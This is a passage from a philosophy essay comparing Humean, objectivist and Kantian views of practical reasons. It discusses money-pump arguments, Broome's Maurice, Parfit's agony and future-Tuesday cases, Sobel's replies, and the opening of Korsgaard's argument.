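Gustafsson therefore changes the order of the offers, and the dean announces them all in advance. First, she may pay a small sum to keep the full professorship and end the meeting. If she refuses, he will offer to exchange it for the associate professorship. If she refuses that as well, he will offer the assistant professorship. She reasons backwards:

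- At the last offer she would accept, because she prefers the assistant professorship to the full one.
- So at the second offer she would really be choosing between the associate and the assistant professorship, and she would take the associate one.
- So at the first offer she is really choosing between the full professorship minus a small sum and the associate professorship. She prefers the first of these, and pays.

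She could have kept the full professorship without paying by refusing all three offers, but her foresight leads her to pay.

The argument assumes that she decides at each point by considering only what she can still get. Someone who resolved at the outset to refuse everything, and kept to it, would lose nothing, though Gustafsson thinks this solution has its own problems. The argument also assumes that preferences are irrational if they would lead to such a loss in even one possible situation. Most of us will never meet this dean, but Gustafsson replies that whether a person is rational shouldn't depend on whom she happens to meet.

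This is the kind of argument a formalist needs, because the academic loses by her own standards. It assumes only that she prefers having more money, not that money is good.

### Must we be able to compare everything?

Completeness is more controversial. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, it requires a person to be able to compare a world in which two more people learn to read with one in which two more people live to sixty. Many philosophers think rationality constrains the judgements she makes but does not oblige her to make one about everything. Most decision theorists require only that she *could* fill the gaps without becoming inconsistent.

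Having no preference is different from being indifferent. If Nadia were indifferent between the concert and the hospital, a free drink at the concert would make her prefer the concert. If she can't compare them, the drink probably won't give her a preference.

This makes a money pump possible. Suppose she has a concert ticket with a free drink. She exchanges it for the visit, and then exchanges the visit for a ticket without the drink. Each time, she does not think the new option is worse than the one she gives up, yet she has given up a drink for nothing. But her preferences did not require her to make either exchange. Gustafsson constructs a longer series of offers in which, given some further principles, she is required to pay at the first step.

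One of those principles is that what she has already turned down must not affect what she chooses now. Gustafsson regards the lost drink as a sunk cost. But she could protect herself by never accepting something worse than what she has already given up, and that rule seems sensible for a person who can't compare her options. The case for completeness is therefore weaker than the case for transitivity, where the person can compare all her options.

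If Nadia's preferences are incomplete, we can represent them by a *set* of utility functions. The concert's utility might range from 0.6 to 0.85 across the set. Then she should go to the hospital if there is a 0.9 chance that her brother is awake, and to the concert if the chance is only 0.5. At 0.8, some of the functions rank the hospital higher and others the concert, and theorists disagree about what she should do. Some recommend the option with the higher minimum expected utility, but others think this is far too cautious. People who care about several very different things may often face such choices, and the formal account then provides little guidance.

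### Two readings of preference

So far, "preference" could mean either a pattern in what a person chooses or would choose ("revealed preference") or a mental attitude that helps to explain those choices. Most philosophers mean the attitude, which they usually take to be a judgement that one option is more desirable than another.

On the choice reading, completeness is automatic, because a person who must choose will choose something. Her utility function then summarises her behaviour. It would be circular to say that Nadia went to the hospital *because* it had higher utility, since it has higher utility because she goes there. On the attitude reading, utility measures something in her mind that could explain why she goes. She may also choose against her preference, through weakness or by mistake, so her preferences set a standard that her choice can fail to meet. But completeness becomes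 doubtful, since she may have formed no judgement about how the options compare.

A third proposal gives up the connection with the person's attitudes. A review of José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discusses the view that decision theory describes which outcomes are in fact *better*, so that utility measures goodness. According to Bermúdez, this would let us assess choices of a kind the person has never faced, but she could not use it to guide her actions. A Humean can't adopt this view, because it requires facts about what is better.

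### Dreier: all the rationality a Humean needs

Dreier (1996), in *Rational preference*, asks what "utility" would have to mean for decision theory to be a theory of practical rationality. An economist who wants to predict what companies do might define it as profit. That definition would not help a Humean, who wants to know whether a person is acting rationally given whatever she wants, because that person may not care about companies' profits. Dreier says he hopes decision theory can serve as a theory of practical rationality, because he finds Humeanism very attractive and thinks Humeans will have to rely heavily on decision theory.

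Decision theory appeals to the Humean because she wants to avoid claims about what is worth wanting without accepting that every choice is rational. With it, she can say that the academic's circular preferences are irrational and that Nadia should go to the hospital given a 0.8 chance, while finding no fault with Viktor. If the theory gives her all this, she doesn't need objective values to explain how people can fail to be rational.

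John Broome, an English philosopher and economist, calls such a person a *moderate* Humean. An *extreme* Humean thinks rationality permits any pattern of preferences. Broome argues that the moderate position is unstable, because the axioms exclude nothing until we decide which differences between outcomes may matter.

### From Allais to Maurice

Decision theorists were redescribing people's options long before Broome objected. The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known case in 1953. In one version, someone draws one of a hundred tickets:

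| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Lottery 4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer Lottery 2 to Lottery 1 because they think it would be foolish to risk a certain $2,400. They also prefer Lottery 3 to Lottery 4 because they may well get nothing either way, so they might as well try for the larger prize. But the last column is the same within each pair, so by Independence it should make no difference to either preference. Without that column, the two pairs are identical. With u($0) set at 0, the first preference implies that 0.34 × u($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u($2,500), and the second implies the reverse.

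A common response is that winning nothing is worse in Lottery 1 than in Lottery 3, because one turned down a certain $2,400 and will regret it. If we describe the outcomes as "$0 with regret" and "$0", the inconsistency disappears. This seems fair to people who do mind regret, but the same method can remove any inconsistency.

Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, makes the point with a man called Maurice. He prefers Rome to mountaineering and home to Rome, but he prefers mountaineering to home. His preferences go round in a circle, so he seems to be irrational. Maurice replies that we have described his options too crudely. If he stays at home when he could have gone to Rome, that is just a quiet holiday. If he stays at home when he could have gone mountaineering, he is a coward. He therefore has four options to rank, and he ranks them without any circle:

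home (instead of Rome) ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home (instead of mountaineering)

Here ≻ means that he strictly prefers the first to the second. Maurice's explanation sounds reasonable, but anyone could make a similar move. Label each option with whatever the person turned down in order to have it. No outcome then occurs in more than one choice. Transitivity only connects choices that have an option in common, so it has nothing left to connect. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, reconstructs the rest of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

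1. If people may distinguish outcomes however they like, transitivity rules out no pattern of choices.
2. We could prevent this by counting two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other.
3. Or we could let people draw any distinctions they like, but hold that rationality sometimes requires them to be indifferent between the outcomes they have distinguished.
4. Either rule implies that some preferences are irrational in themselves, however well they fit with the rest.
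5. A Humean can't accept that.
6. So she must become an extreme Humean or stop being a Humean.

Transitivity still implies that Maurice must prefer home (instead of Rome) to mountaineering, since he prefers home (instead of Rome) to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering. But nobody can offer him that choice, because if he is choosing between home and mountaineering, staying at home is no longer staying at home instead of going to Rome. Broome therefore states his conclusion in terms of *practical* preferences, which are preferences between things a person could choose between. He argues that a moderate Humean has to let people have any practical preferences.

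Money-pump arguments don't help a strict Humean. The academic could say that paying to keep a full professorship she could have kept for nothing is a different outcome from having a full professorship minus the same sum in other circumstances, and that she likes it much less. She would then refuse to pay. To deal with this problem, Gustafsson adopts a principle like the one in step 2, which counts two outcomes as the same if rationality requires indifference between them. He then says that Maurice may care about being a coward but not about the mere fact that one alternative was available rather than another. That is plausible, but it is a judgement about what people may rationally care about. The best-known defence of the formal account's central axiom therefore relies on the kind of claim a strict Humean wanted to avoid.

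### Sen: consistent for what purpose?

The economist Amartya Sen raises a related doubt in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), where he argues that we can't tell whether someone's choices are consistent without referring to something outside those choices, such as her objectives, values or norms. In the later *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?*, he concludes that the idea is bizarre.

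In one example, a guest offered two slices of cake takes the smaller. When her host adds a third slice, bigger than both, she takes the one she had passed over. This breaks a standard consistency condition, since adding a slice she doesn't take should not reverse her choice between the other two. Her choices make no sense if she wants as much cake as possible, but they do if she wants as much as she can have without taking the biggest slice. We can't tell from these choices alone which she wants.

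A new option can also carry information. Someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but decides to stay at home when he learns that there will also be cocaine. He doesn't want the cocaine, but he learns something about the acquaintance from the offer.

Sen's argument is most damaging to a formalist who identifies preferences with choices. A formalist who treats preferences as attitudes can agree with him, because she never thought she could tell from choices alone whether the guest was consistent. But she still faces Broome's problem, since Maurice can say that his attitudes are toward finely described outcomes. Hudík, in *When x Becomes x'*, remarks that theorists have no systematic way of telling when an option on one menu is the same as an option on another. They have relied on intuition and their skill in building models.

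Leaving the descriptions coarse is no solution either, because it makes sensible people look inconsistent. *Rational Powers in Action II* gives the example of Mary, who prefers apples to pears but might still prefer a perfect pear to a dry apple. Specifying that the apple is fresh doesn't solve the problem, since a fresh apple can still be poor. But if the descriptions become too fine, inconsistency becomes impossible.

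### What can a formalist reply?

She could accept Broome's conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes philosophers who treat expected utility theory as a way to organise what we know about someone's desires and beliefs, not as a test that person might fail. We then use transitivity to decide how finely to describe Maurice's options. If his preferences seem to go in a circle, we have missed something that matters to him. This may be a good method for understanding people, but it gives up the theory's main attraction for a Humean such as Dreier, because the academic no longer does anything irrational either.

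Mamou thinks Broome expects decision theory to do something outside its scope. Anyone applying the axioms must first describe the options, and the description is supposed to include everything the person cares about. Maurice has four options and is consistent if cowardice matters to him, but he has three and is irrational if it doesn't. He can't claim that both descriptions are complete, but the theory need not settle which one is.

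Mamou supports this with a well-known experiment about a disease that threatens 600 lives. People usually prefer a programme that will certainly save 200 to one that has a one-third chance of saving everybody. When the experimenters describe the same programmes by the number who will die, people usually prefer the gamble. Psychologists call these preferences inconsistent, and Mamou points out that this assumes the subjects care only about how many live and die.

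This seems right about the mathematics. The theorem applies to preferences over outcomes, however we choose them. But a moderate Humean is supposed to give an account of rationality, and if the choice of description is a separate matter, her account is incomplete. Mamou grants that someone might still refute Humeanism at the earlier stage of choosing a description, and suggests that a theory of how to describe decisions will need a notion of caring that current decision theory lacks.

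Dreier had already proposed something similar. In a passage that Mamou quotes, he would ask Maurice whether he prefers hiking to staying at home because he cares about how the hike compares with that alternative. If Maurice has never noticed that his preferences are circular, or has noticed and doesn't care, they are irrational. Dreier's test is a preference that nobody can act on. If Maurice ranks staying at home instead of going to Rome above mountaineering, he really does distinguish the two ways of staying at home.

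The test assumes that preferences are attitudes, since on the choice reading Maurice can't have the preference being tested. Mamou also objects that the test checks the wrong preference in some cases. Mauricette has the same circular preferences as Maurice, for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home, and she loves Rome even more. But going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick, so she prefers home to Rome. She fails the test because she doesn't prefer staying at home when she could have gone to Rome over skiing, though her preferences seem no less reasonable than Maurice's. Dreier could instead ask her to compare going to Rome when she could have stayed at home with going to Rome when she could have gone skiing. But he would have to know in advance which relation mattered to her, or check them all.

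### Could caring supply the standard?

Mauricette's case suggests that the test is only evidence of what the person cares about, which is more basic. Suppose Nadia prefers going to a concert to staying home, staying home to visiting her sick brother, and visiting him to going to the concert. She explains that it would be heartless to go out and enjoy herself instead of visiting him, but not to stay home because she is tired. If she cares about not being heartless, we should expect signs of it elsewhere. She might feel ashamed of ignoring his calls during a party, or be troubled if she found herself losing such scruples. If there are no other signs of it, she has probably invented the distinction to excuse her circular preferences.

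A Humean can use this standard because it depends on what Nadia cares about, not on whether heartlessness is worth avoiding. Someone with the same three preferences who didn't care about being heartless, or about any other difference between the two ways of going to the concert, would be irrational. A rule about which differences a person in fact cares about can limit the descriptions without condemning any end, though Broome assumed that only a rule about which preferences are *rational* could limit them.

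The standard works only if caring is more than having the preferences in question. Otherwise Maurice could prove that he cares about each difference by pointing to the very choices he wants to excuse. Caring in Frankfurt's sense is more than this, since it includes a commitment to go on wanting something, but it is too demanding for everyday cases. A person who likes lemonade on hot days and cocoa on cold ones can reasonably treat lemonade in the heat and lemonade in the cold as different outcomes, even if she has no commitment to go on wanting either. If weaker attitudes count, someone can more easily claim a slight dislike of whatever difference would save him from inconsistency. Perhaps it is enough that the attitude explains other things he does and feels, besides the choices in dispute.

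A formal account with this addition is no longer purely formal. To tell whether Nadia is consistent, we would need to know what she cares about as well as how she ranks her options, and of two people with the same rankings, one could be consistent and the other not. Viktor would still satisfy the account, and so would someone who sincerely cared, all his life, about which options he had turned down, for its own sake. Broome would presumably say that a difference in which options were turned down can't justify a preference, and a Humean would answer that Broome is now criticising the man's ends.

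## The objective view: reasons that hold whatever we care about

On the objective view, some facts give a person reasons whatever she cares about, so her ends are open to criticism. The view's best-known defender is the philosopher Derek Parfit, and Joseph Raz, T. M. Scanlon and Warren Quinn (not the Quinn who reviewed Frankfurt's book) argued along similar lines. Some of their arguments are meant to show that a desire alone gives nobody a reason, and others that some reasons require no desire. One could accept either conclusion without the other.

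### What makes something worth wanting

Parfit (1984) observes that his reason for reading a book is usually that it is witty, or that it explains why the universe exists, and seldom that he wants to read it. Schroeder would agree, since he treats desires as background conditions, but he thinks the wit counts in favour of reading only because of some desire the reader has. Objectivists think the wit makes the book worth reading, and that wanting to read it is a sensible response to its wit.

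Scanlon supports this in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) with an example about himself. He keeps looking at advertisements for new computers, and their features attract him, although he judges that the features would not benefit him. If his judgement is right, the attraction doesn't seem to give him even a slight reason to buy one. Raz similarly held that a reason is a fact that makes an action good in some respect, and that people want things because they see some good in them.

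This view allows for many odd desires. Thomas Nagel imagined someone who wants there to be parsley on the moon, simply because he likes the idea, and Parfit calls this "an excellent whim". But Parfit finds it irrational to want something that is in no respect worth wanting. Suppose a man wants to suffer great pain next month, though he knows that he won't enjoy it and that it won't relieve any guilt or do him any other good. Most of us would think there was something wrong with this desire, even if it fitted perfectly with his others.

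### The man who turns on radios

In *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993), Quinn imagines a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he finds switched off. The man doesn't want to hear music or the news, or to end the silence, and he sees nothing good about a radio's being on. Quinn thinks this disposition may explain what the man does but gives him no reason to do it. If a desire were only a disposition to act, it would be hard to see how desires could give anyone reasons.

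Parfit mentions a somewhat similar impulse that real people have. Some people at the edge of a precipice want to jump, though they have no wish to die. Some of them want to soar through the air, which is worth wanting ("We can rationally envy birds"). Others have no such wish, and their desire to jump may simply be irrational.

An irrational desire can still give someone a reason indirectly. A claustrophobic man who knows he is in no danger has a reason to leave a small room, because he intensely dislikes being there. If silent radios made Quinn's man miserable, he too would have a reason to turn them on, so the example must assume that they don't bother him.

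A Humean could reply that the man has something more like a reflex than a desire, since people who want something usually enjoy the prospect of it, find their thoughts returning to it and notice considerations in its favour. That is fair, but it concedes that a mere disposition to act does not supply a reason. Schroeder could say instead that the man has a reason with almost no weight, like the reason to eat your car. But the reason to eat your car is that it contains iron, and the only fact Schroeder could cite for the man is that the radio would be on.

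The example counts less clearly against views that base reasons on caring or valuing. Frankfurt can agree with Quinn, because he also denies that every desire gives a reason. But the man might also accept his disposition, be sorry to lose it and think of a day without radios as wasted. He would then care about turning them on, in Frankfurt's sense, and Frankfurt would have to say that it is important to him. This is easier to accept than the claim that the disposition alone gives him a reason, perhaps because we assume that anyone so devoted must get something out of it.

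Quinn's radio man isn't a counterexample to Street's view, because she thinks that to value something is to take oneself to have reasons, and he takes himself to have none. To challenge her, objectivists need an example of someone who sees reasons where there aren't any. Parfit suggests people who believe in a code of honour, who may have no reason to fight the duels it demands. But Street can answer that most duellists also value staying alive. A duellist whose other values all supported the duel would raise the same question as the coherent Caligula, and the radio man doesn't help to answer it.

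### The agony argument

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit offers three arguments against the theories he calls subjective, on which all our reasons depend on what would satisfy our desires or aims. As Sobel, in *Parfit’s Case against Subjectivism*, points out, the agony argument is the only one that Parfit calls "decisive". It runs as follows:

1. Everyone has a reason now to want to avoid future agony, and to try to avoid it.
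2. According to subjective theories, a person's reasons all depend on her present desires, or on the desires she would have now if she deliberated well and knew the facts.
3. Someone could know that she will be in agony, deliberate perfectly, and still have no present desire that avoiding it would serve.
4. So subjective theories imply that she has no reason to avoid it.
5. So subjective theories are false.

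Many Humeans would say that indifferent Nadia has no reason to visit her brother, but far fewer would say that she could have no reason to avoid being burnt next week.

One objection is that the third step is impossible, because a sensation isn't agony unless the person having it badly wants it to stop. Parfit replies that this is true only of present agony. Nadia will want her future agony to stop when it comes, but she may not now want to avoid it. Sobel agrees that people can know they will desperately want to be out of Hell without being moved by the thought. Another objection is that Nadia's future desire gives her a reason today. Parfit answers that the theories he is discussing appeal only to present desires. These include Williams's theory, which makes even prudence optional.

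Schroeder could point out that agony next week would interfere with almost anything Nadia wants, so she has a reason to avoid it after all. But that treats agony as bad only because it gets in the way, like a missed train, and leaves out how agony feels.

Parfit (2017) says in *Responses* that his main objection to subjectivism concerns people who do want to avoid agony, not the imaginary person who has no such desire. When we remember being burnt or whipped, subjectivists must say that what we remember gives us no reason to *want* to avoid such pain, even if everyone does want to avoid it. Subjectivists can accept this consequence and ask what a further reason would add for people who already have the desire. Still, what agony is like does seem to give us a reason to want to avoid it, since we would describe the agony if someone asked why we want to avoid it.

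Parfit's own account of agony weakens this point a little, because it makes his best example of an objective reason depend on an attitude for which there is no reason. He thinks that no sensation is bad in itself, that it is bad to have a sensation one dislikes, and that we have no reasons for such likes and dislikes. He loves cold showers and others hate them, but neither he nor they are making a mistake. Nor are the many people who can't bear the sound of squeaking chalk but don't mind other squeaks that are almost the same.

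### Sobel: a reason she will have later

Sobel accepts that everyone has a reason to avoid future agony, and argues that a subjectivist can explain it. He begins with present agony. Parfit says that disliking a sensation is not a desire, partly because we can dislike only what we are feeling now and partly because a dislike, unlike a desire, can't be fulfilled. Sobel replies that these points show at most that disliking a sensation differs from wanting to be rid of it. Disliking could still be another kind of desire, and it would be the kind a subjectivist should trust most, because nobody is better informed about a sensation than the person having it.

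To deal with the case of future agony, Sobel proposes the *Reasons Transfer Principle*: if a person will later have a reason to get something, she has a reason now to help herself get it. Next week Nadia will have a reason to be free of agony, so she has a reason to pack her painkillers today, whether or not she cares about it today.

Parfit would say that a subjectivist can't use this principle, because it requires people to care about something. Sobel answers that it doesn't require anyone to care about particular things initially, only to take account of whatever she will care about later. Subjectivists already accept another requirement on the outcome of deliberation, that preferences be transitive. If Parfit still refused to call the theory subjective, Sobel would give up the word, since all reasons would still come from attitudes that people have no reason to have. Sobel's reply seems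 right. The agony argument counts against Williams, and against any theory limited to present desires, but not against the broader idea that reasons come from what people favour.

Sobel discusses several difficulties with the principle. In one, a boy of five wants to ride a fire engine when he is fifty. If future desires can give reasons, this past one may seem to give the man a reason to ride. Sobel replies that perhaps basic reasons come only from desires about what is happening when we have them. The man then has no reason to ride, but Nadia's dislike of her agony, when it comes, will still count.

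A harder case is someone who knows that he will become vicious and want to torture people. The principle seems to give him a reason to start preparing now. Sobel admits that cases like this need more discussion. A subjectivist can't reply that wanting relief from agony is worth providing for and wanting to torture isn't. The subjectivist could exclude future desires that conflict with the person's present values. But someone's present values might also oppose her own future relief from agony, and Parfit thinks her agony would still give her a reason.

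In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Nagel asked why Nadia should have to take account of concerns she doesn't have yet but not of concerns that other people have. Sobel answers that a person exists over time, so Nadia's later concerns are hers, while her brother's never are. On Sobel's theory, she has a reason to avoid her own agony next week but may have none to relieve her brother's.

The agony argument doesn't show that she has that reason either. In 1984 Parfit thought that having no concern at all for others was deplorable but perhaps not irrational, and he deliberately left open whether we have reasons to help people whose needs we don't care about. To say that Nadia should visit, an objectivist must also claim that suffering gives reasons to people other than the sufferer. This claim is plausible, since her brother's pain is as bad for him as hers would be for her, but someone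 could deny it while accepting every step of the agony argument.

### Future Tuesdays

Parfit's best-known example of irrational concern is a man who cares about his future in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain or pleasure on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. When Tuesday arrives, he minds the agony as much as anyone would. He has no false beliefs, and he knows that the agony will be just as painful, that he will be the one who suffers it, and that Tuesday is only a conventional name. Parfit says that the man prefers the worse of two pains for no reason, and that this is irrational.

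Because this man is so bizarre, Parfit compares him with people who are more like us. Many of us care more about the near future, and will put off an ordeal even if this makes it worse. Parfit (1995) rejects this too, because putting off the ordeal won't make it hurt any less when it comes. Another imaginary man cares equally about everything in the next twelve months, and half as much about everything later. He would choose three weeks of pain thirteen months from now over two weeks of pain eleven months from now, because he counts the three weeks as only one and a half. A third gives generously to flood victims within a mile of his home, and nothing to those a quarter of a mile further off. In each case the person draws an arbitrary line between things that are no different in themselves.

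Michael Smith thinks that a subjectivist can explain what is wrong with the Tuesday man, because the man's desires are less unified and coherent than ours. Parfit objects that a preference is arbitrary only if the facts give no reason for it. If we call it arbitrary to care less about pain on Tuesdays, but not arbitrary to care less about milder pain, we are already saying which facts give us reasons to care. This objection resembles Broome's argument about Maurice, and it is a good reply to Smith. It is less effective against Sobel, who needs only the principle that the man's reasons next Tuesday are also reasons for him now.

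Street answered Parfit in her paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, she distinguishes two ways of understanding the man. In the first, his preferences change at midnight and he regrets the operation he has arranged, so his earlier and later selves effectively work against each other. On Sunday he would pay to move a mildly painful operation from Wednesday to Tuesday, where it would be agonising, and on Tuesday he would pay a good deal more to move it back. A Humean can criticise him for this without making any claim about the value of pain.

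On the second, he is indifferent to Tuesday's pain even while he is having it, so he never regrets his choice. But if he doesn't mind the pain, by Parfit's definition he isn't in agony, and Parfit has no ground for saying that he chose badly.

Street concludes that a coherent man of this kind is conceivable but would be extremely strange. She thinks we feel certain he is mistaken because, as with Caligula, we picture an ordinary human being, who will scream on Tuesday and wish he had chosen differently.

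This is convincing about the second man, but Parfit described the first. The first man isn't so alien, since people who keep postponing the dentist do something similar on a smaller scale. At one minute to midnight on Monday, he knows what is about to happen to him and would do nothing to prevent it. If his reasons depend only on what he values at that moment, Street has to say that he has no reason to prevent it. Most people will think that he does. There may also be a third kind of man, who hates the pain while it lasts but even then stands by his decision to have it on a Tuesday. He may be the best test of the two views, because he really is in agony and isn't in conflict with himself in the same way.

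### Matters of taste

Objectivists also face awkward cases, such as matters of taste. Sobel prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla, and it seems obvious that this is why he has a reason to choose chocolate. Parfit and Scanlon say that the reason comes from the enjoyment, not from any desire. Sobel replies that enjoying a taste consists at least partly in favouring it. If two people have exactly the same sensation but only one likes it, only that person has a reason to seek it out. Since Parfit agrees that neither has any reason to like or dislike the sensation, the difference in their reasons seems to come from their attitudes.

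Chris Heathwood accepts that pleasure involves desire, but argues that the reason it gives us comes from the whole state of having an experience and wanting it at the time. He thinks this state is good for anyone to be in, and the desire is only part of it. Sobel thinks this restates the subjectivist's view, because on Heathwood's account nothing about the experience matters except that the person wants it.

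Sobel (2019), in *The Case for Stance-Dependent Reasons*, concludes from cases like our taste in ice cream that not all reasons are independent of our attitudes. He regards these cases as "the thin end of the wedge", because objectivists who admit that attitudes create some reasons must explain why attitudes don't create the rest. He suspects that the resulting theory will look like two theories stuck together.

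The objectivist has a better answer than Sobel allows. As Parfit explains, an objectivist can hold that everyone has reasons to promote her own future well-being, whether or not she cares about it, and that her well-being consists partly in getting what she will like or want. On this theory, Ronnie has a reason to go dancing, Bradley has a reason to stay at home, and both have a reason to avoid agony, so the theory is hardly disunified. In practice, it also has much the same implications as Sobel's theory for how a person should treat her own future. The two theories differ over other people, because the objectivist can add that their well-being matters too and Sobel can't.

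### The comparison with belief

Suppose Nadia hopes that her brother isn't seriously ill and would rather not know. If his test comes back positive, she has a reason to believe that he is ill, and her wishes don't weaken it. Reasons for belief seem to hold whatever a person wants. Objectivists conclude that reasons independent of desire aren't especially mysterious, and ask why reasons for action should be different.

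According to Parfit, Hume answered that reasoning is concerned with truth, and a desire can't be false. Parfit replies that there are reasons for acting as well as for believing, so we can criticize a desire if its object gives us no reason to pursue it. That view is possible, but beliefs and desires still differ. A belief is correct only if it is true, and evidence bears on whether it is. The corresponding standard for desires would be whether their objects are worth wanting, and Humeans deny that there is such a standard. Some Humeans also claim that evidence gives us reasons only because we want true beliefs or find them useful. This is hard to believe about Nadia, who would be unreasonable to ignore the test even if she neither wanted the truth nor found it useful.

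Markovits uses the comparison with belief to defend Williams's conclusion, and also suggests that desires, like beliefs, can be justified by fitting together well. Parfit objects that beliefs conflict when they can't all be true, whereas desires conflict only when we can't satisfy them all. Someone who wants to save one person's life and another person's sight, but can't do both, isn't irrational for wanting both. Markovits's suggestion also has the peculiar implication that our reason to want to avoid agony is that this desire makes our set of desires more coherent, when the obvious reason is that we would hate being in agony.

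Jurjako compares the two kinds of reason differently, using a simple model of an agent who adjusts her beliefs to the evidence and maximises expected utility. For such an agent, a reason to believe something is a fact that makes it more probable, and a reason to do something is a fact that raises its expected utility. Both count as reasons because they help guide a rational agent. But a Humean can still treat them differently on this model, because the expected utility of a visit depends on what Nadia wants, while how probable the test makes the illness doesn't. So the comparison with belief defeats the objection that no reason could be independent of our desires, but it doesn't show that any reason for action is independent of them.

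### Jurjako's reply to the charge of incoherence

Jurjako replies directly to another of Parfit's three arguments, which is aimed at theories that appeal to better-informed desires. On these theories, we have most reason to do what would fulfil the desires we would have if we knew and had considered the facts. Their defenders add that we ought to learn more about the possible outcomes before making an important decision. Parfit sees no reason to do this unless the outcomes may have features that give us reasons to want or prevent them. He argues that if outcomes do have such features, the objective view is true, so these subjectivists rely on the view they reject.

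Jurjako answers that the features of an outcome may give us reasons that depend on us. Someone choosing a flat should find out whether it is noisy, because she may turn out to mind the noise. She can have this reason without thinking that noise is bad regardless of how anyone feels about it. This seems a good partial answer, but Enoch could still ask why her informed reaction should have more authority than her present one.

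The reply also risks becoming trivial. If "she has a reason" just means that she would be moved if she were rational and informed, the theory amounts only to the claim that informed people would be moved by what would move them. Jurjako therefore allows that the idea of a reason may be impossible to define, and treats the theory as an account of what makes statements about reasons true. Parfit recommends the same change to Markovits, but he warns that a subjectivist who says only this must still accept that what agony is like gives us no reason to want to avoid it.

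Jurjako's theory doesn't clearly settle the agony argument. On this theory, a fact is a reason for a person if she would be disposed to act on it under conditions of rationality. Rationality here is a thin idea that includes avoiding self-defeating patterns of action and desire. The Tuesday man who keeps paying to undo his own arrangements is plainly defeating himself, but someone who doesn't care about next week's agony and will have no chance to undo anything may not be. To show that she has a reason to avoid the agony, Jurjako would need something like Sobel's principle.

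### How we could know, and why we would be moved

Parfit thinks that some facts are reasons whatever we care about, and that we can recognise some of these truths by thinking about them. *Does Anything Matter*, a popular article inspired by *On What Matters*, compares seeing that one has a reason to avoid future agony with seeing that 1 + 1 = 2. Parfit adds that such truths don't require any strange objects, just as arithmetic wouldn't be false if numbers didn't exist.

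The comparison is most convincing for agony, which nearly everyone agrees there is reason to avoid. People disagree much more about what we owe to strangers, and so do careful philosophers, who don't disagree about simple sums. Street also worries that natural selection would have made us hate agony whether or not we had any independent reason to avoid it.

Jurjako finds the mathematical comparison puzzling for another reason. Truths about numbers aren't about us, but reasons are supposed to guide what particular people do and to have weights that suit their circumstances. His critic Sun replies that an objectivist can allow for circumstances. For example, Sun has a reason to phone his mother when she is expecting his call, but not when she is napping. Jurjako asks why this is a reason for Sun and not for anyone else, and suggests that it is because Sun cares about her. If she had always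 treated him badly, he might have no reason to call.

But that example doesn't clearly support the view that reasons depend on caring. A son may still care about a mother who treated him badly, or not care about one who was kind. An objectivist can say that the kindness or cruelty itself makes the difference to his reasons. As Jurjako says, the objectivist will eventually reach a claim she can't explain further, but Frankfurt's regress of importance also ended with something unexplained.

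Parfit thinks that many philosophers have confused a fact's counting in favour of something with its power to motivate. On his view, if Nadia knows what next week's agony will be like and is unmoved, she still has a reason to avoid it, and the failure is hers. This view is consistent, and it avoids Williams's argument by denying that a reason must be able to move the person who has it. But most people who believe that they have a reason are moved by it to some extent, and objectivists need to explain why. They usually answer, as Owen Wingrave's family could, that rational people are disposed to act on such beliefs.

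As Williams objected, that leaves open what would make the beliefs true. It also leaves open how we could know that they are true. Her brother's illness helped to cause the test result that Nadia read, and so her belief that he is ill, which is how we explain her knowledge. Most objectivists don't think that facts about reasons cause anything, so they can't explain our knowledge of reasons in this way. They have to rely on the comparison with mathematics, where philosophers also disagree about how we know what we do.

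## The Kantian view: reasons that come with being an agent

Objectivists have trouble explaining how we could know about reasons and why reasons move us. Kantians try to explain both by starting from the person who acts. They agree with Humeans that nothing would be a reason if nobody valued anything. But they think that anyone who acts on reasons is committed to valuing certain things, whatever else she cares about. If they are right, indifferent Nadia has overlooked one of her own commitments, and she could discover it by thinking about what she is already doing.

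### What Williams left open

Christine Korsgaard accepts Williams's demand that a reason be able to move a rational person, but she denies that this helps the Humean. In *Skepticism about practical reason*, Korsgaard (1986) separates two doubts about whether reason can guide action without desire. One is whether reason alone requires us to do anything, and the other is whether it could motivate us to do it. She argues that the second doubt depends on the first. If rationality requires Nadia to give weight to other people's needs, her indifference to her brother's loneliness shows only that she is not fully rational. She is like someone who fails to draw a conclusion that her beliefs plainly imply.

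This is a good reply to the argument about Owen Wingrave, which assumed that deliberation can only work on the motives a person already has. If some principle were part of deliberating well, Owen would bring it to his deliberation whatever his motives were. Williams could accept this and still ask the Kantian to identify such a principle.

### From having reasons to valuing humanity

Korsgaard tries to supply it in *The Sources of Normativity*, a set of lectures she gave in 1992. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

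1. People, unlike other animals, can step back from a desire and ask whether it is really a reason to act. While they are asking, they can't go ahead without an answer.
2. To answer, a person needs some principle for deciding which desires to act on.
3. Nothing outside her can simply impose this principle, since she could step back from that too. She has to see it as expressing who she is.
4. So she needs a *practical identity*, which Korsgaard describes as "a description under which you value yourself".
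5. Most such identities, such as being a sister or a musician, are ones she might give up. But she can't give up being a creature who needs some practical identity in order to act. Korsgaard calls this her humanity.
6. Her other identities give her reasons only because she is a creature of this kind. So if she treats anything as a reason, she must value her own humanity.
7. She must also value the humanity of everyone else.

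When someone says "I couldn't live with myself if I did that", she means that the action would damage her practical identity, her idea of who she is. Korsgaard thinks all obligations arise in this way. But practical identities differ. A knight may believe that he must fight a duel or lose his honour, and in his society he may be right that he would lose it by refusing.

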